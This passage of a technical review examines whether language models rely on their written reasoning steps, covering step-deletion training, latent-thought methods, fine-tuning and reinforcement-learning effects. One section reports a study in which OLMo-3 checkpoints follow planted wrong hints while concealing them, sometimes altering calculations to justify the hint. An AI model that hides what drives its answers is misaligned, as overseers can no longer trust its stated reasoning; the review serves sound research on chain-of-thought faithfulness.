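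They then used causal tracing to find which activations affected the answer. They changed a token in the question, recorded the resulting activations, and inserted these one at a time into a run on the original question. They measured each activation's effect as the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer. For the comparison and sorting tasks, the important activations in models without steps were mostly in layers 1 to 7, while models with steps showed no clear pattern. For composition, the model with steps showed a strong sequential pattern in the middle and upper layers.

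The missing pattern does not establish that the answer was independent of the written values. If the experimenters changed only the question and left the values as they were, a stepwise model should hardly be affected, because everything it uses would still be there. If they changed the values too, altering one would often leave the same entity ranked first. Each tracing result also describes the model at only one point in training, so the results cannot show whether reliance changed as the gap opened and closed.

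### How the two studies fit together

Some of the apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues comes from the noise in their training data. Their model stopped using its written step when a tenth of the training examples had a wrong step but a correct answer. Pengmei and colleagues used only correct steps, so relying on the step did not lead their models to wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues trained on clean chains, their models also ended up relying on the step. Noise reduces this reliance only if it corrupts the step and leaves the answer correct. Yao and colleagues replaced both the intermediate entity and the answer with random ones in some examples, which damaged learning badly but did not make the question a better guide to the answer than the step.

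The tests also measured different kinds of learning. Wang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same distribution as the training data. Their model still wrote some wrong steps after it had learned the arithmetic, because it had also learned to imitate the noise. Pengmei and colleagues tested their model on entities it had never had to combine. Its wrong steps, which became rarer with training, were probably failures to recall a known fact in an unfamiliar setting.

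A wrong intermediate step affects the answer differently in subtraction and comparison tasks. In modulo-97 arithmetic, any change to the first number in 18−19 changes the result, so a stepwise model that writes a wrong number there gets a wrong answer. If Wang and colleagues had measured the unfaithfulness gap in their four-phase run, it should have been close to zero during stepwise reasoning, then risen to about ten percentage points in the skip-step phase and stayed there, because the model kept writing corrupt steps but no longer used them. A gap is therefore a fairly good sign of skipping in the subtraction task, whereas in the comparison task it may come from ordinary errors that don't change the answer.

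Wang and colleagues intervened on the steps and found that reliance fell. Pengmei and colleagues found that inconsistency rose and then fell, which could happen while reliance stayed high throughout. So the two studies do not establish that reliance changes in opposite orders.

### An experiment that would decide

The experimenter would repeat the comparison task at closely spaced checkpoints before, during and after the peak of the gap, editing the written values so that a different entity has the largest one. If a model has written 65, 72, 68 for Alice, Bob and Chloe, the experimenter could change the 65 to 80. A model that relies on the values should now answer Alice, and one that uses a shortcut from the question should still answer Bob. The experimenter would count only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit, and record other answers separately, so that a model that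 does the task poorly isn't mistaken for one that ignores the written values.

If the models followed nearly all the edits even at the peak, the gap would come from errors in steps they were using. If they kept answering Bob at the peak and switched to Alice later, they would have started with a shortcut and then learned to rely on the steps, the true reverse of the arithmetic result. Jin and colleagues have shown that this kind of tracking is practical. They repeated the same edits at successive checkpoints and identified 68 problems on which a model stopped following the edit between one epoch and the next.

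A second run, with a tenth of the written values corrupted and the answers left correct, would test whether noise explains the difference between the studies. If it does, the model trained on corrupted steps should follow the edits at first and later stop, while the model trained on clean steps keeps following them.

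## Training that removes the steps on purpose

In the four-phase run, the arithmetic model stopped using its written step but kept writing it. Researchers can also delete the steps from the training examples, so the model has to answer without them. If the model learns to carry out the steps in its activations rather than in text, it has internalised them. It may instead learn an easier rule that usually gives the right answer, and accuracy on ordinary test questions does not always distinguish these outcomes.

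### Deleting the steps a few tokens at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, started with models that wrote full solutions, then shortened those solutions as training continued. For 12×34, the steps of long multiplication are 48 and 360. The digits are written in reverse, which makes them easier to predict, so the full example reads 21×43 = 84+063 = 804. The first deletion removes the 8 from the steps, the next removes the 4, and so on until only the question and the answer remain. In the experiments, the schedule removed eight tokens per epoch (one pass through the training data). The steps for multiplying two nine-digit numbers are 246 tokens long, so removing them all took about 31 epochs.

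The table shows the percentage of correct answers after three kinds of training. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems in words.

| Task and model | All steps written | Steps gradually deleted | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 100 | 100 | 29 |
| 5-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 100 | 95 | 1 |
| 9-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 100 | 99 | 0 |
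| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 41 | 30 | 13 |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 74 | 31 | 28 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 68 | 51 | 38 |

GPT-2 Small, which has only 117 million parameters and 12 layers, learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. It answered 11 times faster than the model that wrote its steps. It can't have memorised the answers, because the training set had 808,000 problems and there are about 8×10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers. An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained an emulator to predict the hidden states of a teacher model that wrote its steps. That method reached only 10% accuracy on five-digit multiplication.

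On GSM8K, gradually deleting the written steps during training kept only part of their benefit. Phi-3 did better than Mistral when both wrote their steps, but it kept almost none of the advantage once the steps were removed. How well a model performs with written steps is therefore a poor guide to how well it can internalise them.

The procedure is also fragile. On seven-digit multiplication, training failed when Deng and colleagues deleted 16 tokens per epoch instead of eight. It also failed when they did not reset the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, after each deletion, because the optimiser keeps running estimates that become misleading when the task changes suddenly. And it failed unless they deleted a few extra tokens in about 2% of cases, to give the model early practice at the next stage. Even with both precautions, one nine-digit run solved the task while another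 that differed only in its random seed failed.

Deleting steps from the end of the solution worked much worse than deleting them from the beginning. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because a model can spread the work of the early steps over all the positions of the question, but the last steps depend on the earlier ones, so their work has to fit into the few positions just before the answer.

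GPT-2 Small could not fully internalise 11-digit multiplication. With some of the steps deleted, it still got over 70% right and was four times as fast as when writing out every step. Models can therefore rely on the steps they still write and do the rest internally.

### Letting the model choose what to skip

Deng and colleagues fixed in advance which tokens to delete and when, whereas Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, let the model find its own shorter solutions. They trained Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) on full solutions, with an instruction such as "Solve it in 4 steps" after each question. Then they asked the models to use one or two fewer steps, kept the shortened solutions that reached the right answer, and trained again on these and the full solutions together. After each round, they also trained a separate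 model on the same mixture without the step-count instructions, to see whether it would skip steps unprompted.

The tasks were solving equations written in unfamiliar symbols, addition, and working out which way one faces after a list of turns. On the equations, Llama 2 almost always used the requested number of steps from the start, but only 8% of its answers were correct when it had to skip one. After repeated rounds of training, accuracy passed 90%. On the other two tasks, models trained only on full solutions did not use fewer steps when asked, so Liu and colleagues first had to supply examples that they had shortened by merging or omitting steps.

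After five rounds, Llama 2 used an average of 1.5 steps for additions of up to three digits, down from 2.9, and still got 99% right. Its accuracy also rose on problems longer than those it had trained on, from almost zero to 14% on additions where one of the numbers had four to seven digits, and from 42% to 52% on the hardest lists of turns. Training longer on full solutions did not produce these gains.

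In this method, a shortened solution enters the training data only once the model can get the answer that way, so the pace of shortening adjusts to the model's ability. But the results do not show that the model relies less on what it writes. The models skipped steps by adding several digits at once instead of one, so each remaining step contained more of the calculation. Liu and colleagues counted the steps but did not edit them, and a model that writes fewer steps may depend more on each one.

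### What a multiplication model does instead of writing

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of a small model trained by gradual deletion to find out whether it still performs a real calculation. The model had two layers with four attention heads each, and it multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. When trained only on answers, the same model and a 12-layer model each got less than 1% right.

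Each digit of a product depends on many digits of the question. If a₀ and b₀ are the last digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the digits before them, and so on, then the digit in position k comes from

column total = (sum of aᵢ × bⱼ for all i + j = k) + carry from position k − 1

Each digit is the remainder after dividing the column total by 10, and the carry is the number of tens. For 12×34, the first column total is 2×4 = 8. The second is 2×3 + 1×4 = 10, which gives 0 and carries 1. The third is 1×3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

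In the model with deleted steps, first-layer heads each attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product at an earlier position in the text. When the model was about to write an answer digit, second-layer heads attended to the positions that held the products for that column. Bai and colleagues could also use a simple probe to read the column totals from the model's activations, far more accurately than in the model trained on answers alone. When they changed one digit of the question, the answer digits that depend on it were affected as expected. The probe alone would not show that the model uses the column totals, but these results, together with the model's perfect accuracy, make a calculation much more likely than a lucky guess.

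The network's internal calculation differs from the written one, however. The written steps multiplied the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time, as in 12×4 and 12×30, and kept a running sum. To reach the same result, the network learned to multiply single digits and collect the products by column, a method better suited to its parallel design.

The model trained only on answers first learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the third from the right, but never the other four. A network of the same size could hold the solution, but training did not find it. Bai and colleagues then added a second training target, which made the model predict the running column totals from its activations. With this target, it learned to multiply perfectly without seeing a written solution. It had lacked information about which intermediate quantities to compute, and written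 steps are one way to supply that information.

### Why removing one step at a time makes learning possible

Parity problems show this most clearly. The input is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them, but the model isn't told which k. If it guesses all but one of the positions correctly, the missing number still flips the answer half the time, so its accuracy is no better than chance. Training therefore has no gradient to follow toward the correct positions.

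*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) arranges the steps as a tree in which each step multiplies two earlier values. For example, with eight inputs, the secret positions might be 1, 3, 6 and 8, with values −1, +1, −1 and −1.

| Position | Multiplies | Value | Shown in stage 1 | Shown in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | positions 1 and 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
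| 10 | positions 6 and 8 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 11 (answer) | positions 9 and 10 | −1 | to predict | to predict |

In stage 1, the model has to predict positions 9 and 10 as well as the answer. Those two positions are much easier to learn than the whole problem, because the product of inputs 1 and 3 always matches position 9, while the product of any other pair matches it only half the time. In stage 2, zeros replace the values at positions 9 and 10. The first layer can still compute the original values, so the second layer only has to learn to multiply them.

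Each stage removes a whole level of the tree, so k secret positions take log₂ k stages. With 16 positions this takes four stages, whereas deleting one step at a time takes 15.

Their theorem concerns a transformer with log₂ k layers, where k grows in proportion to n. Each stage makes one weight update, with a prescribed learning rate, on a fresh batch of at least order n^(2+ε) examples, for a constant ε > 0. For large enough n, the largest error on test examples is then at most exp(−Ω(n^(ε/16))) with probability 1 − exp(−Ω(n^(ε/2))), where Ω(x) means at least a positive constant times x. Both the error and the chance of failure therefore shrink rapidly as n grows. By contrast, an earlier theorem implies that training with slightly inexact gradients and no intermediate values does hardly better than chance on this problem, unless the number of examples or updates grows faster than any power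 of n.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Huang and colleagues train only the attention weights and round them to whole numbers after each update. A fixed function does the multiplication. Fixed gates assign each level of the tree to one layer, and a mask stops a step from using anything at its own level or above. Training still has to find which inputs matter, but the gates and mask fix how the solution is organised. In their experiment, a four-layer model of this kind found 16 secret positions among 30 inputs and reached 100% accuracy, with each layer attending to the right pairs at its own level. This does not show that an ordinary transformer would put one step in each layer, because here the gates imposed that arrangement.

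In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a one-layer model. They write the inputs as zeros and ones, so the secret values in the example above are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The answer is 1 if their sum is odd. The written steps are running parities, which here are 1, 1, 0 and 1. The model first learns to produce each parity from the one before. The researchers then delete the steps one at a time, starting with the earliest.

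After the first deletion, the model has to predict the parity of the first two secret inputs directly. It already attends to the first, so it only needs to find the second. Each further deletion adds one more unknown input to a sum that is otherwise correct. Deleting all the steps at once would require the model to find the three remaining inputs together, and finding only some of them would not improve its predictions. If the number of examples in each stage grows slightly faster than the cube of the input length, the theorem guarantees, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, that the final model is right on every possible input. The theorem also relies on a simplified design, in which attention adds up the chosen inputs and a fixed function determines whether the sum is odd.

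### Steps stored across width or depth

The networks in these two proofs solve the same parity problem, one with log₂ k layers and the other with one layer. Parity doesn't require a separate layer for each step, so where the computation happens depends on the network as well as the task.

Tsilivis and colleagues studied the question in more ordinary transformers that had to keep count. A counter modulo 7, for instance, starts at a number from 0 to 6 and adds each input in turn, wrapping around after 6. The written steps list the count after each input. With 15 to 25 inputs, four-layer models failed when trained only on the final count but succeeded when they wrote every count. Gradually deleting the written counts, starting with the first, then often produced models that gave the final count directly. Some runs succeeded even with a single layer.

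A single layer can't perform 25 additions in sequence, so these models must have combined the inputs in parallel. Tsilivis and colleagues also compared models with the same number of parameters but different shapes. Wider models succeeded more often than deeper ones, and models with 25 layers did badly even though they had a layer for every step. The researchers infer that training stores the steps across the network's width rather than its depth.

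The one-layer result is better evidence for this, because a success rate measures how easily training finds a solution, and narrow networks with many layers may just be harder to train. The claim is also limited by the choice of task. Counting can be done in parallel because the order of the inputs doesn't affect the total. Tsilivis and colleagues also had some success with a task in which order matters, but it has only six possible states. A problem whose steps can't be combined in parallel might still need many layers.

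Counters modulo 11 and 13 were harder to internalise than those modulo 14, 15 and 16, although the numbers are smaller. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that a network can split some counters into smaller ones. Counting modulo 15 is equivalent to counting modulo 3 and modulo 5 at the same time, whereas a prime such as 13 can't be split. They prove that the width a network needs grows at most with the sum of the parts, which is 8 for 15 and 13 for 13. This doesn't explain the result for 16, which their construction can't split either because it is a power of a single prime, so its sum is 16. A more compact solution may exist for such numbers, or something else may make primes difficult.

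### A parallel calculation or a shortcut

The word "shortcut" can mean either a method that needs fewer sequential steps or a rule that works only on familiar inputs. The second meaning matters more for reliability. Adding all the inputs at once and then taking the remainder is a shortcut only in the first sense, because it is correct for every input.

Tsilivis and colleagues found signs of the unreliable kind when they tested their counters on inputs with unusually high or low totals. Models that wrote every count did almost as well as on ordinary inputs, but models with deleted steps often failed. In two closely followed runs, accuracy on the unusual inputs fell further as more steps were removed. A counter modulo 7 with 25 random inputs illustrates the likely reason. The total can be anything from 0 to 150, but it averages 75 and lies between 55 and 95 about 95% of the time. A model that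 writes its steps only has to add two small numbers at a time, whereas a model that adds everything at once has to learn the remainder for each total, and extreme totals rarely appear in training.

A model whose reasoning steps were removed during training can therefore answer ordinary test questions almost perfectly without having learned to count in general. The one-layer parity model avoids this problem only because its designers gave it a function that handles every total correctly.

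Tsilivis and colleagues also trained on a random mixture of full, partly shortened and fully shortened solutions, with an indication of how long the answer should be. This worked without any schedule. The same model could answer directly or write its steps, and when it wrote them it did better on unusual inputs than the models trained by gradual deletion. It seems to matter that the training data includes solutions at every stage of shortening, so that each missing step is a small addition to something the model can already do. Which order of removal works can also depend on the network. A simple network without attention, which receives the whole input at once, learned a parity problem when they removed the hints from last to first. That fits Deng and colleagues' explanation of why the same order failed in GPT-2, since the simple network has no narrow gap before the answer.

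### Replacing the steps with hidden states

Deleting a step also removes the computation the model did while writing it. COCONUT, the method described earlier, keeps some of this computation by replacing each step with a hidden state, which doesn't have to represent a single word. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this could help a model decide which of two places can be reached through a network of one-way connections. If A leads to B and C, the first hidden state can represent both, and the second can add everything that B and C lead to. This lets the model search all the routes at once.

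Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, training can produce this behaviour from examples that show only one correct route. This happens because the strength with which the model follows connections rises early in training and then levels off. If it kept growing, places with many incoming connections would crowd out the others. Their analysis assumes that the first layer has already learned to copy the ends of each connection and that the second layer can attend only to the connections, which leaves that layer little else to learn from.

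Jin and colleagues got less encouraging results with GPT-2 on the same kind of problem. As the model's accuracy rose, its answers followed fewer edits to the connections. A model that searched the connections would follow such edits, so GPT-2 must have relied increasingly on some other cue that usually pointed to the right answer.

The decline came from replacing the steps rather than simply from longer training. When Jin and colleagues trained the model for six extra epochs before replacing the third step, it kept following the edits at the same rate. The rate fell in the first epoch after the replacement, and it fell most on problems with exactly three steps, which then had no written steps left.

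Replacing a written step also removes the training target that specified what the step should contain. Jin and colleagues restored part of this target by training each hidden state to predict the first token of the place reached in the missing step. *SIM-CoT* (2025) also supervises each hidden step and reports more stable training. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the model followed 30% of the edits at the end of training, compared with 10% without the added target, and was also more accurate. When they also mixed in earlier examples that still had written steps, accuracy reached 96%, compared with 76% for a model that wrote all its steps, but the model followed only 28% of the edits, compared with about 70% for the model that wrote its steps. These experiments used one small model and one task, but they agree with the multiplication results that a model is more likely to keep the intended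 calculation if training continues to specify its intermediate results.

The multiplication model also had no such target at the end of its training, yet it kept doing a real calculation. The difference may lie in the tasks, since no easy cue predicts the middle digits of a product, but several may predict the correct choice between two places. Jin and colleagues' results on two versions of the school mathematics problems also suggest this, because the hidden states lost influence only in the version with two options.

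### Hidden thoughts in a chess model

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, applied the COCONUT method to chess, using the open model Qwen3-14B. The model first learned to write a five-section explanation, beginning with king safety and checks, followed by a move. Kshirsagar then replaced the sections one at a time, each with two hidden states, or latent thoughts. The share of legal moves was 38% with all five sections written, 46% with one replaced and 48% with two. It dropped to 19% with three replaced, and Kshirsagar stopped there. Removing an entire section at each stage may have been too fast, as deleting 16 tokens per epoch was for Deng and colleagues.

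He then tampered with the four latent thoughts of the model that had two sections replaced, and repeated the tests after reinforcement learning that rewarded legal and strong moves.

| Latent thoughts | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48% | 58% |
| Same average vector for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random noise of normal size | 48% | 60% |
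| Removed | 44% | 57% |
| Removed, with padding in their place | 39% | 53% |
| Set to zero | 1% | 9% |

Replacing the thoughts with an average vector or noise made no difference even before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning did not cause the model to ignore their content. It made the model better at producing legal moves and somewhat more robust when the thoughts were set to zero. The collapse when the thoughts were set to zero is weak evidence that the model relied on their content, because the model had never encountered such an input and noise did no harm.

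Each figure comes from 100 positions, so the tests could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points. Kshirsagar repeated them on 1,000 positions and found the same pattern, but did so only for the model after reinforcement learning.

He concludes that latent reasoning helped mainly by shaping the model's weights during training. The results fit this, but the model still wrote the other three sections of its explanation, on captures, threats and improvements, before giving a move. It may have relied on those sections or chosen the move directly from the board. Editing a threat in the text and checking whether the move changes would help show which.

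## Supervised fine-tuning of pretrained models

Wang, Alazali and Zhong, who trained the small arithmetic models, warned that prolonged training on written solutions may teach a model to skip its steps. Testing this directly in a pretrained language model would require fine-tuning it on such solutions and editing its written steps at several checkpoints. No study published up to late 2026 appears to have done this. Most of the available evidence comes from comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, or from comparing two different models, and it neither confirms the warning nor rules it out.

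### Cutting the steps before and after

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions (MedQA), everyday reasoning questions (CosmosQA) or school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They then adapted three tests from Lanham and colleagues. They kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a model's reasoning steps and either asked for the answer immediately, replaced the remaining steps with dots, or had another model reword the remaining steps. In each test, they counted how often the answer matched the one the model gave after its original chain.

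After Lobo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on MedQA or CosmosQA, it kept its answer more often when they cut its reasoning steps short or replaced them with dots, so it seems to have relied on the steps less. Fine-tuning had little effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They suggest that larger models need smaller weight changes to learn a new task. GPT-4 also relied less on its reasoning before fine-tuning, since where they cut it made little difference to its answers.

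After fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B kept its answer less often, on average, when its reasoning steps were reworded. Lobo and colleagues also count this as a loss of faithfulness, but a model that ignored its steps would not react to their wording at all. Llama-3-8B apparently needed its later steps less but became more sensitive to their wording, unlike the skip-step arithmetic model.

The steps also got worse. In one example, the model fine-tuned on CosmosQA answered a medical question with ten steps, nearly all of which repeated that the patient had eye pain or blurry vision and needed immediate attention. Cutting such a chain removes no useful information. The arithmetic model, by contrast, kept writing steps that were usually correct but stopped using them.

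This study hardly tests the warning about written solutions, because most of its training examples had no steps. Those examples trained the models to go straight from question to answer, which could easily make steps less necessary. Only the GSM8K examples included written solutions, and the Llama models trained on them relied on their steps more than those trained on MedQA or CosmosQA. Training also lasted only two epochs.

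A before-and-after design also cannot show how reliance changed during training. If cutting the steps changes 40% of answers both before and after fine-tuning, that share may have stayed constant, or it may have risen to 80% and fallen back. In the four-phase arithmetic run, comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed stepwise reasoning altogether. If reliance has declined, two measurements cannot show whether the decline would continue with more training.

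### Replacing the steps

In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's reasoning chain with a random one and measured what share of its accuracy the model lost. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to follow instructions, and one after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses.

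| Task | Pretrained | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication | 100% | 92% | 60% |
| GSM8K | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 9% | 5% | 12% |
| Average | 40% | 32% | 30% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that SFT generally weakens the link between steps and answer. (Their text gives a lower average for DPO, 13.8%, but its per-task figures average 30%.) About 70% of the fall after SFT comes from ProofWriter. Both before and after fine-tuning, the model lost nearly all its accuracy without its own chain on GSM8K, where written steps help most obviously. A score of 0% is also hard to interpret, because Fu and colleagues recorded zero whenever the random chain raised accuracy.

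Distillation is closer to the training that the warning describes, because it fine-tunes a model on long solutions written by a stronger one. Fu and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Both were built from the same pretrained model. The distilled model was more accurate (84% against 76%), but its answers depended on the reasoning steps about as much.

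Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tested the same two models, among others, and reached a different conclusion. They asked the models for an answer before and after reasoning, on multiple-choice questions about common sense, law school reasoning and science. Distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases on average, and instruction-tuned models in 25%. By this measure, training on written solutions is associated with more reliance on reasoning, contrary to the warning.

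Part of the difference may come from the answers the models gave before reasoning. A model that guessed at random among four options before reasoning to an answer would change its answer 75% of the time, which is not far from 65%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that distilled models started out much less certain. Fine-tuning on long solutions may have made these models worse at answering immediately, which would make their reasoning steps more necessary without changing how the models use them. The test used by Fu and colleagues could instead understate reliance on the steps. A distilled model writes long reasoning and then a shorter explanation, and they replaced only one of these at a time. If both contained the result, the model could still get it from the one that wasn't replaced.

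### Following a model through fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues came closest to tracking how fine-tuning affects reliance on written steps. Besides their models with hidden reasoning states, they trained one GPT-2 model on fully written solutions for 50 epochs and another on answers alone, and tested both at every epoch. The test edits the question, so it gives only indirect evidence of reliance on the steps. At their best checkpoints, the model that wrote its steps followed 72.5% of the edits, and the model trained on answers alone followed 0.3%. If the first model had learned over 30 epochs of written solutions to answer directly in the way the second did, it should have followed far fewer edits. It probably still used its steps, as the arithmetic models did when they trained on clean examples.

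Training for dozens of epochs is also realistic. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of updates, OLMo-3-7B became more accurate when trained many times on a small set of long solutions than when trained fewer times on a larger set. The gains faded at around 32 to 64 epochs. Editing the reasoning steps at checkpoints from such a run would test the warning well. The result would also matter for reinforcement learning, since developers often fine-tune on expert solutions beforehand.

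The content of the examples probably matters as much as their number. *CASE* (2026) proposes fine-tuning on altered chains, along with biased and empty instructions, so that the model learns to take its answer from the steps. In the arithmetic task, an altered chain might be 2×9−19 → 30−19 → 11, which would not appear in a set of correct solutions. SFT could therefore strengthen reliance on the steps if its examples required it. Post-training as a whole need not change reliance much. Xin found that the pretrained and post-trained versions of Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters differed in reliance by no more than 0.03.

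### Thinking that leaks into direct answers

Developers also use fine-tuning to teach one model two styles of response. In a hybrid model such as Qwen3, the user adds /think to the prompt to request long reasoning in a marked block, or /no_think to request a direct answer with that block left empty. On a mathematics problem, even the direct answer usually contains a short worked solution.

Models with both a thinking mode and a direct mode often still reason in direct mode. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B on problems from AIME24, a mathematics competition. The model solved 63% in thinking mode, using about 11,400 tokens per problem, and 24% in direct mode, using about 4,100. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, used about 1,700. On the easier problems of MATH500, Qwen3-8B's direct answers contained 646 words that signal second thoughts,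 such as "wait" and "hmm", while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers contained none.

To isolate the effect of mixing, Wang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three sets of 80,000 examples. One set had only long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, one had only short solutions, and the third mixed long and short in a ratio of 5 to 4. These are the results on MATH500:

| Training examples | Mode tested | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | "Wait" and similar words, in total |
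|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long only | thinking | 87% | 4,341 | 99,149 |
| Short only | direct | 53% | 430 | 0 |
| Mixed | thinking | 86% | 4,539 | 105,655 |
| Mixed | direct | 77% | 2,971 | 64,622 |

Mixed training left the thinking mode almost unchanged but made direct answers seven times as long. Wang, Yang and colleagues suspect that the long examples dominate the weight updates and crowd out the short style. This is plausible because, if the training examples were about as long as the outputs in the table, long reasoning would make up roughly 93% of the tokens in the mixed set.

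Training the model first on long reasoning alone, and then on a mixture of long reasoning and direct answers, reduces the leakage. With 20,000 examples, this order cut the direct answers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 2,214 tokens to 870 on MATH500, and from 5,654 to 1,847 on AIME24. Two-phase training also shortened them with larger training sets. The proposed explanation, which remains untested, is that in the second phase the model mainly has to learn when to use each style.

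The best-known figures from this work come from a less controlled comparison between training on 80,000 examples in a single mixture and training on 140,000 in two phases. With the two-phase training, direct answers on MATH500 shrank from 1,086 tokens to 586, and the number of marker words fell from 5,917 to 522. Some of the change probably comes from the extra data, because larger mixed sets also shortened direct answers. Accuracy on MATH500 stayed at about 63%, but on MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics exam questions, it fell from 81% to 61%, apparently because the leaked reasoning had been helping the model there.

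Two-phase training does not always work. In *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 54,000 examples, and the model's direct answers on AIME24 still contained an average of 6.01 marker words. They then gave each layer two copies of its feed-forward block, the part that processes each token separately, with one copy for each mode. This reduced the average to 0.35 and raised direct-mode accuracy from 35% to 45%, so sharing those weights between the modes must cause some of the leakage.

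A hybrid model's output mode affects how much it writes before its answer, whereas mixed reasoning concerns what a single answer depends on. A model in thinking mode could write pages of reasoning and still compute its answer from the question alone, while a model in direct mode could write 18−19 and give an answer that depends completely on that step. Counting tokens or occurrences of "wait" cannot distinguish these cases, so leakage is not evidence that a model has entered the mixed phase.

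### OLMo-3 at each stage of training

The developers of OLMo-3 published checkpoints from each stage of its training, so others can compare the stages within one model family. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dhoot tested the pretrained model and the versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (RLVR). He chose 100 exam questions that the pretrained model could usually answer, planted a wrong answer as a hint in the text around each question, and collected 20 responses per question from every checkpoint. Another model judged whether the responses that followed the hint acknowledged its influence.

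The pretrained model followed the hint in about 10% of responses. SFT nearly doubled this rate, to the highest of any stage, but the share of these responses that concealed the hint fell to 43%, the lowest of any stage. After DPO, the model followed the hint slightly less often and concealed it in more than half of the responses that followed it. RLVR reduced the rate of following the hint to its lowest level and left the concealment rate about the same.

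The pretrained model concealed the hint most often, but mainly because its output was disordered. In 85% of these responses, it rambled or repeated the question without discussing the hint, and in others it answered before reasoning or wrote no reasoning. The improvement after SFT is smaller than it looks, because more responses followed the hint after SFT. Roughly 8% of all responses then followed it without mentioning it, compared with between 5% and 10% before.

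These figures measure hint following and disclosure, not reliance on the written steps. After DPO, for example, the model often changed a constant or dropped a minus sign so that its calculation arrived at the planted answer. The altered steps hide the hint, but the final answer may still depend on every one of them. Dhoot also compared responses with and without written reasoning. He reports that reasoning generally helped the model catch bad hints, except after DPO, when the model used it to justify them. With reasoning, his unfaithfulness score was lower by 0.08 before fine-tuning, 0.11 after SFT and 0.13 after RLVR, with no clear difference after DPO. It is unclear what this score means for a response without reasoning. Even if writing steps changed some answers, only editing the steps would show whether their content was responsible.

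In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) intervened on the reasoning steps that the SFT, DPO and RLVR versions of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct used to add numbers of two, four or six digits. He gave each model chains written by the others. All three did about equally well with the same chain, and all did best with chains from the RLVR model. The later training stages evidently improved the chains the models wrote more than their ability to use them.

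He also blocked the model's attention to single passages of its chain and measured how much its later predictions changed. Blocking a passage that applied a carry, such as "2+4+1 (carry)", changed them less after SFT than after DPO or RLVR. But when the models wrote their own continuations, blocking that passage alone disrupted the sum little more than blocking a random one, perhaps because the preceding passage also contained the carry. Blocking both passages disrupted the RLVR model clearly more than blocking a random pair. The disruption was similar in the SFT model, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish it from the effect of blocking a random pair.

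When comparing answers with and without steps, Dalton counted only responses that finished, which left 383 problems for the SFT model and 291 for the RLVR model. His three checkpoints each come from the end of a training stage, so they cannot show whether reliance rose or fell during SFT itself.

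## Reinforcement learning on final answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores only the final answer, so its effect on reliance depends on whether the written steps help the model get that answer right. Training increases the model's reliance on the steps when they help, but if the model can learn the task without them, they often lose what little influence they had.

### What the reward reinforces

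A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same question, a program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes every token of a response more probable if the response's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The reasoning steps and the final answer share the same advantage.

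Suppose a model answers 2×9−19 modulo 97 eight times, writing 18−19 as its intermediate step in four responses and mistakenly writing 17−19 in the other four. A stepwise model computes its answer from the step it wrote, so it answers 96 after 18−19 and 95 after 17−19. Only the responses with 18 earn a reward, so training makes the model more likely to write 18. A skip-step model doesn't use the written step and answers 96 all eight times. Every response earns the same reward, so the rewards don't favour 18 over 17.

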